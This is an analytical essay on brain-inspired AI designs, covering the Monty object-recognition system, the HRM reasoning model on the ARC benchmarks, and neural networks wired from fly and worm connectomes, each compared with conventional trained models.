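Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm before turning to neuroscience, argues in Fast Company Middle East's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles* that AI has borrowed far too little from the brain. A language model learns from text and cannot check it against the world, whereas a person who reads that all dogs have purple fur can go and look at some dogs. Brains learn by moving their sensors, predicting what they will sense next and correcting the prediction when it is wrong. They also store what they sensed together with where they sensed it. Hawkins expects systems that work this way to replace deep learning at the centre of AI, although he thinks deep learning will remain useful for language.

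The complaint about text is weaker than it used to be, because developers now adapt such models to control robots. Hawkins's point about how knowledge is stored is more specific, and his team has built a system to test it. The mammalian cortex contains many similar columns of neurons, and he proposes that each one learns models of whole objects through movement. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) sets out a design in which copies of one learning module, each standing in for a column, would model objects through any sense and at any level of abstraction.

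Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, including Hawkins, tested the first version, called Monty, on 77 household objects in a simulator (*Thousand-Brains Systems*, 2025). Monty's sensor covers only a small patch of an object at a time. For each patch, the program extracts a position in space, the direction the surface faces, its curvature and its colour. During learning, it stores these readings in a three-dimensional map of the object.

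To recognise an object, Monty keeps a large set of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, an orientation and a location on that object. When the sensor moves, Monty shifts each hypothesised location accordingly and checks whether the new reading fits its map of the object at that point. A hypothesis gains evidence if the reading fits and loses evidence if it clashes with the object's shape. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, Monty can move its sensor to where the mug's handle should be to tell them apart.

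Monty correctly identified 98.6% of the objects in orientations it had learned and 93.0% in random new ones. With both new orientations and noisy readings, it identified 88.1%. It still identified 73.1% when every surface was also the same blue.

To compare Monty with trained networks, Leadholm and colleagues restricted it to a fixed viewpoint and trained vision transformers (transformers for images) on the same objects. After a single view of each object, Monty was right about 50% of the time and a transformer trained from scratch about 30%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A transformer already trained on 14 million photographs named the objects about as well as Monty, but was much worse at working out their orientation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, the transformer forgot earlier ones, while Monty forgot very little.

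Leadholm and colleagues also estimate that the photograph-trained transformer needed about 528 million times as many arithmetic operations in training as Monty did. Nearly all the transformer's operations went into training on those 14 million photographs, from which it learned more than 21,000 categories that Monty has never had to learn.

The results are good evidence that Monty learns these objects from few examples, but weaker evidence for the theory of cortical columns. Monty's designers built in the geometry of solid objects, so it doesn't have to learn what happens when a mug turns round, as the transformer does from pictures. The researchers say their work is closest to robotics programs that recognise an object by working out where they are on a stored map of it. Comparing Monty with one of these programs would have been a better test of what the cortical theory adds, but the researchers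 compared it with transformers instead. A single module can also do all the learning and recognition, and adding more made recognition faster but left accuracy about the same.

### How much did a brain-like hierarchy help?

In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design that Sapient says was inspired by the brain's processing at several speeds. The network has only 27 million parameters. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

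ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested this claim that August. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32% on puzzles that are not available online, which ARC Prize calls impressive for such a small model. The model scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The testers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computing power, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

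HRM benefited much more from feeding its draft answer back into itself and revising it several times. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and more revisions eventually doubled it. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two further studies that found that the split into two modules was not the main reason for HRM's performance. One of them, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, introduced an even simpler recursive network and won ARC Prize's award for the best paper of 2025.

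Engineers had already built transformers that refine their output in a loop, so they didn't need to get the idea of repeated revision from the brain. HRM's revision may still be brain-like, since brains are full of feedback. The tests are still useful to anyone who likes the hierarchy, because they show which part of the design to work on.

HRM is also narrower than its headline score suggests. It receives a code number for each puzzle and can attempt only puzzles whose numbers it saw in training. When the testers trained it only on the worked examples from the test puzzles, it scored 31%, compared with 41% after the full training. It seems to learn each puzzle's rule mostly from that puzzle's own examples.

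### Networks wired like a fly or a worm

Monty and HRM follow general ideas about the cortex. Other researchers take an animal's connectome, let a program relearn the strength of each connection, and train the result on a new task. The fly game demonstrations did this loosely, mostly without checking whether the fly's wiring mattered. Checking this requires comparing the network with a control version whose wiring has been shuffled.

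To make a shuffled version of the real network, a program repeatedly picks two connections, A → B and C → D, and replaces them with A → D and C → B. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs, but after enough swaps almost nothing else about the original wiring remains. The researchers then train both networks the same way. If the real wiring does better, the pattern of which neurons connect to which has probably helped, and not just the number of connections each neuron has.

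In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (October 2026) applied this control to the male fly connectome. Their network had one unit for each neuron and about 25.6 million connections. They taught it sums with answers up to 100, then tested it on pairs of numbers it had not seen. It scored an average of 92.8% with the real wiring and 67.9% with shuffled wiring.

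A second network was trained on a 100-word language. It received simulated sensations from the fly's legs, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another, and had to match each of two scenes to the description that gave the events in the right order. The network with the real wiring scored 61.6% and the shuffled versions scored 44.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In a further test, none of 20 shuffled networks did as well as the real one.

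This result is surprising because flies aren't expected to do addition. But the difference may come from something simple that the shuffling removed. In the fly, about 30% of connections have a partner running the other way, compared with about 0.5% after shuffling. If these two-way connections account for the difference, an engineer could add them to a random network and ignore the rest of the fly's wiring. Cho and colleagues suggest testing this with shuffles that preserve such features. Their network also didn't distinguish connections that excite from those that inhibit, so it was far from a copy of the fly's brain.

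Other studies found little or no advantage. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that a network with the fly's visual wiring learned to detect motion no faster than a randomly wired one when both started from scratch. It had learned faster in an initial comparison, but both networks had then begun with settings already trained on the real wiring. The real network had also needed less activity, but this advantage disappeared when the random wiring preserved each neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

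Dhiman's test was fairly weak, because training lasted only five or ten steps and the shuffling left at least two-thirds of the connections in place. Cho and colleagues left less than 1% in place. Dhiman could have missed an advantage that takes longer to appear or that survives partial shuffling.

A brain circuit's real wiring can lack a clear advantage even at the circuit's own job. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Yad on a model of the ring of neurons that tracks the fly's heading. The real wiring beat 24 of 30 shuffled versions at holding a heading, too few to rule out luck, and did worse than all 30 at updating the heading from the fly's turns. However, training had adjusted the model to its task, so the result doesn't show that a fly would do as well with shuffled wiring.

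The choice of task seems to matter. In *Biological Connectomes as a Representation for the Architecture of Artificial Neural Networks*, Schmidgall, Schuman and Parsa (2022) found that a worm's movement circuit helped a simulated swimmer but did much worse than an ordinary network at running on legs and reading handwritten digits. Cho and colleagues' result is interesting partly because it doesn't fit this pattern. But it comes from one fly and two small artificial tasks, so other teams need to repeat it before anyone can conclude that fly wiring is useful in general.

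### The record of general-purpose models

None of these systems is nearly as capable as the best trained models. On ARC-AGI-1, where HRM scored 32%, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 98.5% for the company's new model. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Hawkins cares about, because the player has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% in one with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. People can solve all the games. So a general-purpose model can now learn a good deal by exploring on a screen, though these results don't show that it could do the same with a robot's hands.

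These scores measure capability. Comparing the amount of training data would favour the small systems, since HRM trained on variations of 960 puzzles and Monty on 14 views of each object. Biological brains also learn from relatively little data. Stanford HAI calculates that a person would have to play 450 games of Go a day for 30 years to match the 4.9 million practice games of one champion program. But the count of games leaves out how evolution helped prepare the human brain to learn.

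Energy use has to be compared separately. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while supercomputers use millions. Much of the brain's efficiency may come from its hardware, which uses energy for speed and reliability only where they are needed. Digital chips have to switch very reliably at every step, so running a copied connectome as software on them would not save this energy. Monty's operation count suggests it would use little energy, but Leadholm and colleagues did not measure energy directly.

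### Must AI follow the brain?

People who expect trained networks to keep outperforming designs taken from the brain often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping. Engineers don't face the limits under which brains evolved, so the best design for a computer may be quite different from a brain. This argument fits the bitter lesson, and the benchmark record supports it on capability.

The history of flight supports Hawkins slightly more than this suggests. The Wright brothers ignored flapping, but Wilbur Wright watched how buzzards twisted their wing tips to keep their balance and used the idea in his controls. It is hard, though, to know in advance which features of an animal are worth copying.

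Some researchers think the brain's most useful feature is its training signals. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Körding proposed that the brain trains different regions with different signals, which change as an animal grows up. A language model begins with one main signal, its error in predicting the next word, while a baby seems to have others. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which babies saw one object apparently pass through a wall and another fail to fall. They then pushed the first against solid surfaces and dropped the second. Whatever makes babies curious about such surprises also determines what they learn from next.

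Cho and colleagues kept the fly's wiring but trained it with an ordinary measure of error. If training signals matter more than wiring, experiments like theirs test the less important part. A fairer test of this proposal would keep one artificial network and change only its training signals. Zador argues that innate wiring is important, since many animals behave competently with little experience. The two views are compatible, because genes also have to build the circuits that produce the training signals.

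### What a good score leaves open

Stanford HAI's essay opens with physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." It doesn't follow that people understand whatever they can create. Sapient created HRM and presented its hierarchy as the key to its success, but the hierarchy contributed little in the later tests. Cho and colleagues built a network that adds, but no one can see how it carries a one by looking at its 25.6 million trained connection strengths. Someone would have to reverse engineer it, as researchers do with language models.

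Monty's success also does not show that the cortex works the same way, since its score would be just as high if cortical columns did something else. A low score would not refute Hawkins's theory of the cortex either, because the programming could be at fault. To support the theory, experimenters would have to find neurons in a column that track a location on an object, then show that disturbing those neurons makes the animal misjudge where on the object it is touching or looking.
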